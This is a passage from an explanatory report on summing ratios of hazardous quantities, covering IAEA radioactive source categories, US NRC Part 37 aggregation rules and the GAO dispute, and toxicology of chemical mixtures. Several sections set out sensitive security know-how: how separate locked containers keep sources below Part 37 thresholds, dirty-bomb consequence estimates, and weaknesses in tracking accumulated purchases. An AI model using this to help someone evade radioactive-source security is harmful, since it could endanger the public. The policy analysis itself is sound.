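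| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Industrial radiography sources, which take images of welds | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | High-activity fixed gauges; tools for surveying oil wells | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, though unlikely |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Lower-activity gauges; bone densitometers | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the exempt amount | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

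The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of the D value. The IAEA set another at 10 because a source of that size could deliver a life-threatening dose in a fairly short time. This left some very powerful sources in the same category as much weaker medical ones, so the IAEA added a boundary at 1,000. It relied on professional judgement and experience of accidents to set both this boundary and the one at 0.01.

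### Adding sources together

Paragraph 3.5 of the 2005 guide, which has the reference number RS-G-1.9, applies the sum of ratios to sources that are close together:

Aggregate A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₙ ÷ Dₙ)

Here Aᵢ,ₙ is the activity of source i of radionuclide n, and Dₙ is that radionuclide's D value. The regulator adds up the activity of each radionuclide, divides each total by that radionuclide's D value, and adds the results.

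An industrial gauge containing 0.05 TBq of caesium-137 has an A/D of 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, which puts it in Category 4. Three such gauges in one storeroom have an aggregate A/D of 1.5, which puts them in Category 3. Twenty have an aggregate A/D of 10, the minimum for Category 2, and reaching Category 1 would take 2,000.

Twenty gauges are exactly on the boundary, so rounding the divisor can change their category. If the regulator divided by the Sandia team's figure of about 0.118 TBq instead of the published 0.1 TBq, the aggregate ratio would be about 8.5 and the gauges would stay in Category 3.

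The regulator compares the same sum with all four boundaries, so the relative weight of two radionuclides is the same in every category. For example, one terabecquerel (TBq) of cobalt-60 always counts as much as about 3.3 TBq of caesium-137. Under Seveso, by contrast, the relative weight of two chemicals can differ between the two tiers.

Addition also has a physical basis here, because a person near several sources receives a dose from each. These injuries occur only above a certain dose, so two sources that are each too weak to injure someone can do so together. But the person has to be near both, because the dose from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so that at 10 metres it is a hundredth of the dose at 1 metre.

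The three gauges together contain 0.15 TBq of caesium, which exceeds the pocket limit only if someone takes all three sources out of their shielding and carries them all at once. A person one metre from the bare sources would receive about 0.5 Gy in 100 hours, half the limit in the room scenario. The aggregate is therefore a better measure of what a thief or scrap dealer could do with the whole collection than of the danger to someone working beside it.

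### One sum for every kind of accident

Where the Seveso Directive has three separate sums, the IAEA has only one, even though an intact source and a dispersed one injure people in different ways. Consider a hypothetical store with three radionuclides:

| Radionuclide | Activity (TBq) | D value (TBq) | A/D | A/D1 (intact) | A/D2 (dispersed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
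| Cobalt-60 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| Strontium-90 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
| Sum | | | 1.10 | 0.875 | 0.303 |

Each source is in Category 4 on its own, but their aggregate ratio is 1.1, which puts them in Category 3 together. Strontium makes up more than four-fifths of the total activity but only about a quarter of that ratio.

The last two columns show a separate sum for each kind of accident, and neither reaches 1. The combined figure of 1.1 does not correspond to any single accident, because the D values for caesium and cobalt come from the scenarios for intact sources, while the value for strontium comes from those for dispersed material. Since D is the smaller of D1 and D2, the IAEA's sum can never be lower than either of the separate sums, so any error is on the cautious side. A regulator who needs only a rough ranking may reasonably accept this error in return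 for a simpler calculation.

### What the guide leaves to the regulator

The IAEA's safety guides use "should" for recommendations. Regulators "should" categorise individual sources, but paragraph 3.5 says only that they "may wish to" aggregate them. A country can therefore follow the guide fully without ever adding up its sources.

A regulator that does aggregate has to decide which sources are in "close proximity". The IAEA doesn't define the term, but gives the examples of the same room or building for manufacturing and the same enclosure for storage. Suppose a factory has twenty of the caesium gauges, each in a different room. Each gauge is in Category 4 if the regulator counts by room, but together they are a Category 2 collection if it counts by building.

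Paragraph 3.6 adds that sources brought together during manufacture may have different safety implications from those brought together in use, but it does not explain how. One difference is probably that a manufacturer's staff may handle unshielded sources but know what they are handling, while people at a factory that uses sources can forget about them because they are usually shielded and left in place. According to the IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000), a facility may have many gauges, dirt and grease may cover their warning labels, and the owner may lose track of them when it modernises or closes the plant. The same aggregate A/D could therefore call for better handling procedures at the manufacturer and better records at the factory.

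The paragraph also sets no minimum A/D below which a source can be left out of the sum. Two hundred sources with an A/D of 0.005 are each in Category 5, but their ratios add up to 1, which puts them in Category 3 as a group. A regulator could apply the formula to all of them, or decide that tracking two hundred very weak sources is not worth the effort.

When to measure the activity is another open question. Seveso operators count their peak stock, but radioactive sources decay in storage. Iridium-192, which is common in industrial radiography, loses half its activity in 74 days, so a store of it with an aggregate ratio of 1.5 falls below 1 in about six weeks. For the short-lived, unsealed material used in nuclear medicine, the IAEA tells regulators to decide case by case which activity to use.

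### When a collection ranks below its parts

Regulators can move a single source out of the category that its A/D suggests. Some generators that produce electricity from the heat of radioactive decay would be in Category 2 by activity, but the IAEA put all such generators in Category 1 because they often stand unattended in remote places. It also moved a few cobalt-60 level gauges, which measure how full a tank is, down to Category 3. These have an A/D of about 12, but the IAEA put all fixed level gauges in Category 3, partly because few people can get near the stronger ones. The caesium gauge in the earlier example would also be in Category 3 from the start if it were a fixed level gauge.

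The 2005 guide allows the regulator to rely on A/D alone for aggregates, as it does for sources whose use is unknown. Adjustments for single sources depend on their use, portability and accident record. A storeroom with a radiography source, two gauges and a medical source has no single use or accident record on which to base an adjustment. The regulator may still consider other factors, but the guide has no table for mixed collections.

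The aggregate A/D can put a collection in a less dangerous category than each source in it. A typical ytterbium-169 radiography source has an A/D of 0.62, which would put it in Category 4, but the IAEA places it in Category 2 because radiography has caused so many accidents. Fifteen of these sources have an aggregate A/D of 9.3, which on its own would put the collection in Category 3. A sensible regulator would keep the collection in Category 2, which paragraph 3.6 allows but the formula does not require. A safer rule would never put a collection in a less dangerous category than its highest-ranked source.

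### Clean-up costs and economic damage

The D value is based only on severe injuries that appear fairly soon after exposure. It does not account for cancers that develop years later, although the IAEA notes that sources in higher categories generally carry a greater cancer risk too. It also leaves out cleanup costs and wider economic damage.

The IAEA gives two reasons for leaving economic effects out of its ranking. Clean-up costs vary from country to country, whereas the dose that injures a person does not, so a ranking based on injury can work everywhere. Also, nobody had developed a method for measuring and comparing economic effects internationally. The IAEA already knew that such effects could matter, because in 2000 it had described accidents in which a metal manufacturer accidentally melts a source along with recycled scrap. The doses to people may be lower than in the other accidents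 it considered, but the cost to the company may be considerable.

Two collections with the same aggregate can therefore cause very different losses. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 and 0.8 TBq of iridium-192 both have an A/D of 10. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so if a fire scattered both, about 95 per cent of the caesium would remain after two years, compared with about a thousandth of the iridium. The difference matters even for fairly small sources. The IAEA says a dispersed Category 3 source would pose little or no immediate health risk more than a few metres away, but authorities might have to clean up a small fraction of a square kilometre. In a city centre, that area could include many homes and businesses.

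To include such losses, a country could calculate a second set of values based on clean-up costs and run a second sum, much as Seveso sums environmental hazards separately. Whether to include them later became a point of dispute over Category 3 sources in the United States, whose security rules use the Category 1 and 2 limits.

### From three categories to five

The IAEA began work on a classification after a 1998 conference in Dijon, France, on the safety and security of radioactive sources. In December 2000 it published a scheme with three categories, which ranked sources mainly by their use, the form of the material and their accident record. The top category included both industrial radiography sources and irradiators that can hold tens of thousands of times as much activity. The scheme had no common unit, so a regulator could not use it to add different kinds of sources together.

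The IAEA replaced it in July 2003 with TECDOC-1344, which introduced the five categories, the A/D ratio and the aggregation formula. IAEA staff first considered dividing a source's activity by the activity limits in the rules for transporting radioactive material. They rejected those limits because some radionuclides had artificial cut-offs, and chose the D values, which the IAEA had developed for emergency planning.

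Under the 2003 document, the total activity of sources close together "can be treated as one source", including sources on the same vehicle. The 2005 guide made the scheme part of the IAEA's formal safety standards, but left the decision to aggregate to the regulator and excluded packages in transport, which have their own rules. In 2006, the IAEA published the full basis for the D values and extended the list from about 65 radionuclides to more than 400. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) wrote the D values into EU law, using them to define a high-activity source when the directive's own table has no figure for the radionuclide.

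The IAEA's policy is to review each safety standard five years after publication, but by early 2026 it had neither replaced the 2005 guide, RS-G-1.9, nor listed a revision of it among its drafts. *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), a list by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, shows which standard each IAEA draft would revise, and RS-G-1.9 is not among them. The IAEA's own list from March 2026 does not include a revision of the guide either. It does include new criteria for radiological emergencies and revised recommendations on the security of radioactive material, which could change how regulators use the categories without changing the formula.

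## US Part 37: sources behind a single barrier

The IAEA lets national regulators decide whether to add sources together and how close the sources must be to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, settled both points in Part 37 of its regulations. A licensee must add together any sources that someone could reach by breaking through a single physical barrier, such as a locked door. The NRC chose this rule because it wrote Part 37 to prevent theft, and a thief who got through the barrier could reach all the sources behind it.

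Part 37 covers Category 1 and Category 2 quantities, which start at 1,000 and 10 times the D value. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal to relax some of the rules, about 960 licensees hold such quantities. Roughly 260 may hold Category 1 quantities, and the other 700 only Category 2. The licensees include hospitals, manufacturers, industrial radiographers and well loggers, who use radioactive sources to inspect oil and gas wells. State governments license about 780 of the 960 under agreements with the NRC, and their rules must closely match most of Part 37.

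### From security orders to a general rule

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC's rules for radioactive sources were meant mainly to prevent accidental exposure. Afterwards the NRC had to consider how a terrorist might obtain material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. The NRC's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) describes how the agency began with the largest holdings. In June 2003 it sent security orders to certain irradiator operators with more than 370 TBq, and in January 2004 to some manufacturers and distributors. In November 2005 it imposed duties called the Increased Controls on other licensees with Category 1 or 2 quantities. Congress gave it the power to require fingerprints that year, and by the end of 2007 it had used that power across all these groups.

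An order binds only the licensee that receives it, and the NRC can issue one without asking for public comment. The agency therefore turned the orders into a general rule, Part 37, which it published in March 2013 and which licensees had to follow from March 2014. The thresholds come from the IAEA's code of conduct.

### What changes at Category 2

Every licensee has to secure stored sources against removal, watch over sources in use, keep an inventory and report losses. A Category 2 quantity brings further duties. Anyone who works alone with the material must first pass a background investigation covering employment and education and including an FBI fingerprint check. The licensee has to set up a security zone, monitor it continuously for unauthorised entry, and confirm every week that the material is still there. It must coordinate with the local police at least once a year and ask them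 for an armed response if someone tries to steal the material. For a Category 1 quantity, the licensee must be able to detect an attempted removal immediately.

The NRC's *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (Part 37) requires a licensee new to the rules to have its access programme running before its sum of ratios reaches the threshold. A company with a sum of 0.9 that orders a source with a ratio of 0.2 must complete its background checks before delivery or lock up the new source somewhere separate.

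### The sum of fractions

FindLaw's *Category 1 and Category 2 Threshold* reproduces Appendix A to Part 37, which lists 16 radioactive materials with a threshold in terabecquerels for each category. The licensee uses these thresholds to calculate a sum of ratios, which the NRC calls the sum of fractions. Part 37 applies if the sum is 1 or more.

The Category 2 thresholds are ten times the IAEA's D values, so a sum of 1 equals an aggregate A/D of 10. The Category 2 threshold for caesium-137 is 1 TBq, the combined activity of twenty of the gauges in the earlier example. Every Category 1 threshold is 100 times the Category 2 threshold for the same material.

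Appendix A sets no minimum amount, so a licensee has to count every separate source, the material inside devices and any loose material. But radionuclides that the appendix does not list do not count toward the sum, even if the IAEA has published D values for them.

The appendix gives each threshold in terabecquerels (TBq) and, for convenience only, in curies, an older unit. It lists the caesium threshold as 1 TBq or 27 curies, but 27 curies is really 0.999 TBq, so a licensee with exactly 27 curies is just below the limit. Under the Increased Controls, the sum had to exceed 1, so the controls would not have applied to a total of exactly 1 either.

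### A room with two safes

Part 37 treats material as aggregated if breaching a single physical barrier would give access to it and it totals at least a Category 2 quantity. The NRC's *§ 37.3 Scope* applies the main security duties to anyone with an aggregated quantity at any site. Sources at two sites are therefore never added together, even if the same company owns both.

The NRC explained the barrier test with an example in its guidance for the earlier orders. In the version that North Carolina's health department posted, NCDHHS's *Radionuclides of Concern*, a lockable room contains three loose sources and two shielded safes:

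| Location | Material | Activity (TBq) | Category 2 threshold (TBq) | Ratio | Sum for the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose in the room | Californium-252 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.60 | |
| | Cobalt-60 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.60 | |
| | Plutonium-238 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Safe 1 | Caesium-137 | 1.90 | 1 | 1.90 | |
| | Americium-241 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 3.23 |
| Safe 2 | Iridium-192 (two sources) | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

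Each loose source is below its own threshold, but anyone who breaks the lock on the room can reach all three. Their ratios add up to 1.7, so they need the extra controls. The caesium and the americium in the first safe each exceed their own thresholds, so they would need the controls wherever the licensee kept them. The iridium in the second safe reaches only 0.75 of its threshold, so it needs no extra controls while the safe is locked, even though other sources in the same room do.

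The sources in the whole room have a sum of 5.68, and a rule based on that total would cover the iridium too. The NRC counts the safes separately because a thief who gets through the door must still break another lock to reach the sources in each safe.

The NRC's *Radionuclides of Concern*, a variant of the same guidance, lists 0.12 TBq of californium in its inventory but mistakenly uses 0.012 in the calculation. This lowers the ratio from 0.6 to 0.06 and the room's total from 1.7 to about 1.2. The conclusion is the same because the other two loose sources already add up to 1.1. The same mistake could lead a licensee closer to the boundary to put itself in the wrong tier.

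### When the doors are open

A barrier counts only while it is closed. If an employee unlocks the room and the second safe at the start of a shift and leaves both open, the iridium is counted with the loose sources, which brings the sum to 2.45, and it needs the same protection as they do.

Opening a door can also bring a licensee under the rule for the first time. Suppose a room has loose sources with a sum of 0.5 and a locked safe containing sources with a sum of 0.75. Neither group reaches 1, so Part 37 does not apply. If the room and the safe are both open, the sum is 1.25 and Part 37 applies.

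The older guidance combines the two groups only when both barriers are open at the same time. Read literally, the definition in Part 37 is stricter, because if the safe is open inside a locked room, a thief has to break only the room's lock to reach everything.

Since many workplaces lock and unlock these barriers every day, the NRC asks licensees to consider two modes as far as practicable. "Operations" is when staff are using the sources, and "shutdown" is when the sources are in storage. Whether the controls apply at each location depends on the mode with the larger inventory. In the example with the two safes, that mode is operations. For a radiography company it could be shutdown, because crews take their devices to different jobs during the day and return them to one storeroom at night.

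An average of the two modes would be misleading, since a theft happens at one particular time. It would also be hard to switch the controls on and off as the doors open and close, because a licensee cannot investigate an employee's background only for the six hours a day when a safe is open. The Seveso Directive's use of peak stock has a similar effect.

### What a lock is worth

Counting barriers makes sense for theft because a thief has to open two safes one after the other. Each lock takes time, which makes it more likely that the police will arrive before the thief has left. Counting barriers would make little sense for fire, because sources in two safes could burn in the same fire.

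The test also gives licensees a cheap way to avoid the rule. The owner of the three loose sources could lock the californium in one safe and the cobalt in another. The sums would then be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so none of the three sources would need extra controls, even though all of them would still be in the same room. The definition itself sets no minimum strength for a barrier.

The licensee has made the material harder to steal, whereas splitting a bank deposit makes the money no easier to trace. But the new locks protect mainly against outsiders, and the licensee no longer has to carry out background checks on employees, some of whom have keys. Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether an outsider or an employee is the more likely thief, which the sum of fractions doesn't measure.

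In a 2016 evaluation, the NRC counted six thefts of Category 2 quantities since 2003. It attributed them to carelessness or human error and concluded that licensees could have prevented them by following the existing requirements. Some of the thefts involved radiography devices on trucks, so the record is weak evidence about stores where many smaller sources add up to a Category 2 quantity.

### The dispute over well-logging stores

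The main public criticism of the barrier test came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO convened 18 experts in July 2018 for its report *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). They said that well-logging companies were keeping several americium-241 sources at one facility in separate locked containers, each source just below the Category 2 threshold. The total could reach Category 2 or more without bringing the facility under Part 37.

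Suppose a company has five americium sources of 0.5 TBq each, each in its own container. The threshold is 0.6 TBq, so each container has a ratio of 0.83, below the limit of 1. Although the ratios add up to 4.17 across the facility, Part 37 would not require the company to investigate the employees who work alone with the sources.

One of the experts said that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), by contrast, adds up all the material at a facility when it evaluates threats. It would therefore use the figure of 4.17. The NNSA is part of the US Department of Energy and helps licensees improve their security on a voluntary basis.

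GAO divides the risk of a dirty bomb into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the two agencies' methods address different parts of that risk. The number of barriers roughly measures vulnerability, or how hard the material is to take, while the facility's total is closer to a measure of consequence because it shows how much material could be taken. A rule based only on the total would ignore whether a company locks its sources up separately. The barrier test treats five locked containers like five unrelated sites, even if the same fence, alarm and few employees protect all of them.

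GAO recommended that the NRC require additional security whenever a licensee's americium sources at one facility add up to a Category 1 or 2 quantity. The NRC disagreed, saying it had already considered aggregation and was clarifying its guidance. GAO answered that better guidance would not solve the problem, because the companies were doing what the rule allowed. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the NRC reconsider its definition of collocation. According to GAO, the NRC agreed and acted on the recommendation, but five years later licensees could still use separate containers to stay below the threshold.

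GAO does not report how many companies store americium this way, and its public report leaves out quantities that the NRC considers sensitive. The containers in GAO's photograph are set into the ground, where the earth helps shield workers, so some companies may have chosen them for safety and avoided Part 37 only as a side effect.

### Whether a smaller source does less damage

GAO also questioned the thresholds themselves. Since 2004 the NRC has judged the danger of a source by the prompt deaths and severe injuries its radiation could cause. GAO's experts generally agreed that a dirty bomb was unlikely to cause either, and that the more relevant harms were economic losses and deaths during evacuation. One expert noted that the NRC's criteria would not justify regulating even Category 1 and 2 sources.

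GAO supported this argument with two studies in which Sandia National Laboratories modelled a dirty bomb in New York City. The 2017 study used a Category 1 quantity of a radioactive material and the 2018 study used a Category 3 quantity of the same material:

| Estimated consequence | Category 1 quantity | Category 3 quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to US gross domestic product | $30 billion | $24 billion |
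| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 |
| People relocated | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Prompt deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |

A Category 1 quantity has more than 100 times the activity of a Category 3 quantity of the same material, yet the estimated economic loss is only 25 per cent higher. If these figures are roughly right, economic loss is far from proportional to activity, so a sum of ratios cannot measure it. Most of the loss would come from the first small source. To prevent that loss, a regulator would need a lower threshold for single sources more than a better way of adding them together.

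However, the figures are a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. Sandia modelled only two scenarios and did not estimate the uncertainty in its results. It lacked the time and resources to repeat the full analysis for the smaller quantity, so it scaled down some results from the earlier study. The estimates could also be too low. One of GAO's experts described New York as a best case, because the city has solid response plans and many modern buildings whose facades are easier to replace. Neither study considered how likely an attack was.

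In its comments to GAO, the NRC objected that the scenarios were improbable, that Sandia had not accounted for existing protective measures, and that the studies had not been formally reviewed. GAO replied that NRC staff had supplied data for the 2017 study and advised on its assumptions. The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* attributes GAO's recommendations to "faulty assumptions" about the risk and consequences of an attack. It also accuses GAO of ignoring the wider federal effort to prevent one.

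Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a consequence. NRC staff concluded in 2017 that even several hundred Category 3 quantities of a certain material would not make a dirty bomb "of consequence". Sandia found that a single Category 3 quantity of the same material could trigger an evacuation and cause large economic losses. Both findings can be correct, because NRC staff considered radiation injuries and Sandia considered evacuations and economic losses.

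The NRC has considered broader criteria several times. In 2005, its commissioners told the staff not to develop standards for land contamination or economic loss. In 2010, an interagency task force that the NRC chairs recommended considering economic effects, but the NRC staff advised against it and argued that the existing rules gave adequate protection. Yet in 2014 guidance, the NRC described dirty bombs as "weapons of mass disruption" that would cause few deaths from radiation but significant social and economic harm.

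The NRC says it will adopt any measure necessary for security regardless of cost, but will weigh the cost of other measures. It also considers whether a new requirement would interfere with medical treatment or with inspections of bridges and roads. Which measures face a cost test therefore depends on which harms the NRC counts when it decides what is necessary. If it does not count a loss of $24 billion, a measure that would prevent only that loss will always have to pass the test. A regulatory expert told GAO that additional security measures for Category 3 sources would fail it, partly because thieves have taken relatively few of these sources. Another expert was surprised that the United States had no such measures, since the IAEA's guidance includes some.

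### Accumulation across purchases

The barrier test applies to material that a licensee already has in one place, so it does not detect someone building up a Category 2 quantity through smaller purchases. GAO tests in 2007 and 2016 found that the licensing system did not reliably stop a buyer from arranging to acquire a dangerous quantity. After the 2007 test, the NRC began requiring a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before issuing a new licence.

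The 2016 test led to a review by NRC staff, who reported in 2017 that about 1,550 licensees could reach a Category 2 quantity in aggregate. The NRC now counts about 960 licensees under Part 37. Applying Part 37 to everyone who could accumulate a Category 2 quantity might have more than doubled the number of licensees it covered, depending on how far the two groups overlap, including many who would never have reached the threshold.

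The staff recommended against new security requirements to prevent licensees from aggregating Category 3 sources. They had found no evidence that adversaries were trying to steal such sources, and they judged the consequences of an attack too small to justify more protection. They based that judgement on the NRC's usual criteria, which left out the economic losses at the centre of GAO's case. The staff did recommend a narrower rule, under which an unknown applicant would need safety and security equipment in place before receiving a licence. The rule would also have clarified how a supplier should verify a buyer's licence for quantities below Category 2. In March 2024 the Commission, which heads the NRC, rejected the rule that eventually resulted from this work.

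A regulator would need a record of the smaller purchases to keep a running total for each buyer. The NRC's national register contained more than 77,000 sources in 2020, but licensees have to report only Category 1 and 2 sources to it. One of GAO's experts proposed adding Category 3. Without Category 3 entries, the NRC depends largely on licensees to notice when their own sources are about to reach the combined threshold.

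### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, and the agency published its proposal for Part 37 on 9 April 2026. The proposal amends eight sections, mostly to reduce what a licensee must do after its sum of fractions reaches 1. It does not change the definition of "aggregated" in section 37.5, or the thresholds and the sum of fractions in Appendix A.

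Licensees with Category 2 quantities would no longer have to confirm every week that the material is present. The NRC introduced these checks so that a theft by an insider would be noticed sooner. It now considers them unnecessary because staff handle many Category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, in their daily work, and because licensees must still detect and respond to unauthorised removal. The NRC assumes that the check takes a manager one hour a week at each of 700 licensees, and estimates that dropping it would save about $3.2 million a year.

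The argument works better for a single device than for a collection. A radiography crew whose only device is missing will notice at the next job. A storeroom that is in Category 2 because it holds twenty caesium gauges may contain several that nobody has needed for months, and a missing one could be easy to overlook. The NRC does not discuss such collections separately in its reasons for dropping the check.

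Other changes would reduce refresher training and coordination with the police from every year to every three years. The NRC would also end the repeat background investigations done every ten years, since none has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. It would drop a separate requirement to maintain and test alarms, on the grounds that licensees already need working alarms to meet their other duties. The agency puts the total savings at $111.7 million over ten years, including $70.9 million from less frequent training.

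The NRC asked for comments on the whole proposal, with specific questions about background investigations and police coordination but none about the weekly checks. States that license their own users would also have to drop the checks to keep their rules consistent with the NRC's. The chair of the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state and local regulators, wrote to the agency about more time for review, in a letter the NRC lists as *60-Day Extension to Review Proposed Regulation Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026). The comment period still closed on 11 May, about a month after it opened.

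The final rule is behind schedule. In March 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that follows the NRC's published plans, listed it for 26 November 2026. The group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, now gives 31 March 2027. The NRC has proposed that the changes take effect 30 days after publication, so on that timetable the weekly checks would end on about 30 April 2027.

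## Chemical mixtures: testing whether small doses add

Radiation doses from several sources add because the body absorbs energy from each one. The combined effect of chemicals is harder to predict, because two of them may act on the same target in a cell, or do unrelated kinds of harm, or one may disable the enzyme that breaks down the other. Toxicologists have run more than a thousand experiments on mixtures, usually comparing a mixture's measured toxicity with the prediction of one of two standard models.

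### Two models of a mixture

Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, traces the first model to Loewe and Muischnek, who in 1926 treated chemicals with the same target as dilutions of one another. If one chemical is half as potent as another, twice as much of it has the same effect. Toxicologists call this concentration addition, or dose addition:

c₁/C₁ + c₂/C₂ + … + cₙ/Cₙ = 1

Here c₁ is the concentration of the first chemical in the mixture, and C₁ is the concentration at which that chemical alone would have a chosen effect, such as killing half the test animals. The mixture has that effect when the sum reaches 1. This is again a sum of ratios, but each divisor is a concentration measured to produce the same effect, whereas legislators chose the Seveso thresholds.

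Bliss proposed the second model, independent action, in 1939 for chemicals that kill in unrelated ways. An animal lives only if it survives every one of them, so the chances of survival multiply. If E₁ is the probability that the first chemical has the effect, the probability for the mixture is:

E = 1 − (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂) × … × (1 − Eₙ)

If two poisons each kill 10 per cent of the animals when given alone, then under independent action 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, would survive both together and 19 per cent would die. Under this model, doses that have no effect alone also have no effect together, however many there are, whereas under concentration addition each one still counts towards the combined dose.

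### Eight doses too small to detect

Suppose a mixture contains eight chemicals, each at the concentration that gives 1 per cent of the maximum effect, and the test cannot detect an effect below 10 per cent. Independent action predicts a combined effect of 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent, so the test would not detect the mixture's effect either.

The prediction of concentration addition depends on how steeply the effect rises with the dose. A common formula for the curve is E = dʰ ÷ (1 + dʰ), where d is the dose divided by the dose that gives half the maximum effect, and h is the steepness. If h is 2, a 1 per cent effect requires a d of about 0.1. Eight such doses make 0.8, and the predicted effect is 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39 per cent. The table gives the results for three curves, assuming that all eight chemicals have the same one:

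| Steepness (h) | Dose of each chemical (d) | Combined dose | Concentration addition | Independent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.80 | 39% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.216 | 1.73 | 84% | 7.7% |

Doses that are undetectable on their own can therefore have a clear combined effect if they add and either the dose-response curve is steep or there are many chemicals. With a steepness of 2, four chemicals would be enough to pass the 10 per cent detection limit if their doses add, compared with eleven under independent action.

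Independent action cannot be right for every mixture. If the eight "chemicals" were portions of a single substance, their combined effect would have to follow that substance's dose-response curve, which gives 39 per cent.

### Something from "nothing"

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested the two models on eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. The eight included bisphenol A (used in plastics), genistein (found in soya), parabens, benzophenones and hydroxylated PCBs. The team measured the effects in yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogens. They adjusted the amount of each chemical for its potency, so that no single one could account for most of the result.

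Each chemical was well below both the concentration that gives a 1 per cent effect and its no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC), the highest concentration at which a test finds no statistically significant effect. A chemical at its NOEC may still have an effect too small for the test to detect.

The team compared four methods of predicting the mixture's effect. Adding the eight percentage effects could give no more than 8 per cent, and independent action no more than 7.7 per cent. Both methods clearly underestimated the measured effect, which was substantial. Concentration addition agreed very well with the measurements, as did a version of it that converts each chemical into an equivalent amount of a reference substance.

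Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations*, added eleven weak oestrogens, each below its own NOEC, to the natural hormone and found that together they greatly strengthened its action. This was evidence against the common objection that weak imitations could hardly matter beside the body's own, much more potent oestrogen.

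Later tests on fish gave a similar result to those on yeast cells. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* (2005) reports that oestrogenic chemicals together produced an effect of more than 50 per cent at concentrations that had no effect singly. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, extended the tests to mixtures of up to 17 chemicals. They note that concentration addition generally predicts the effects of such mixtures well, although some studies have found small deviations.

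All these chemicals imitate the same hormone, so they are the easiest case for addition. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, argue that the model also works when the mechanisms differ. They cite research in which phthalates and pesticides, each at a dose well below its own no-effect level, together caused undescended testicles and malformed penises in laboratory animals. These chemicals act by different mechanisms, but they all disrupt the development of the male reproductive organs. The result is therefore good evidence for adding chemicals that contribute to the same kind of injury, but weaker evidence for adding chemicals that cause different injuries, such as a liver poison and a lung irritant.

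Concentration addition is also easier for regulators to use because it needs only one figure for each chemical. Independent action needs the whole dose-response curve, which is often unavailable. According to Cedergreen, concentration addition also tends to predict slightly larger effects, so it is the more cautious choice.

### How often mixtures depart from addition

A mixture is synergistic if it is more toxic than the model predicts and antagonistic if less. Toxicologists can measure the difference from the sum of ratios at which the effect actually occurs. A mixture that has the effect at a sum of 0.5 is twice as toxic as predicted. In the two main reviews, any sum between 0.5 and 2 counts as additive, because repeated tests of the same chemical often give considerably different results.

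Cedergreen found synergy in 7 per cent of 194 pairs of pesticides and 26 per cent of pairs of antifouling agents, which keep organisms from growing on ships' hulls. The review also gives 3 per cent for 21 pairs of metals, but 3 per cent of 21 is less than one pair, so the figure means little. Toxicity was rarely more than ten times the prediction.

About 95 per cent of the synergistic pesticide mixtures contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. Both groups interfere with how an animal processes other chemicals. Azoles inhibit enzymes that break down pyrethroid insecticides, so more of the insecticide stays in the body. The herbicide atrazine speeds the conversion of the insecticide chlorpyrifos into a more toxic form. In one experiment, atrazine raised the uptake of chlorpyrifos by 40 per cent and its toxicity fourfold.

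Of the 33 antifouling mixtures with three or four ingredients, 20 were synergistic. Cedergreen suggests this is probably because manufacturers choose ingredients that strengthen one another. Some ingredients also react with each other before they reach an organism. For example, zinc pyrithione and copper form copper pyrithione, which is more toxic.

*Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures* (Martin, Scholze and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,220 experiments on a much wider range of chemicals. The original researchers had reported an interaction in 557 of them, and the review team could recalculate 388 of those. Of the 388, 65 per cent were within a factor of two of the prediction, 20 per cent were synergistic and 15 per cent were antagonistic. The confirmed interactions amount to 11 per cent of all 1,220 experiments, though the team did not recheck those that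 had reported addition.

If the standard were stricter than a factor of two and accepted only sums from 0.8 to about 1.2, just 19 per cent of the 388 would count as additive. Martin and colleagues rejected this stricter standard because ordinary variation between laboratories can exceed that range.

Some of the exceptions were large:

| Mixture | Test | Sum of ratios at which the effect occurred |
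|---|---|---|
| Five parabens | Hormone receptor in hamster cells | 0.01 |
| Prochloraz (an azole) and esfenvalerate (a pyrethroid) | Water fleas, field conditions | 0.03 |
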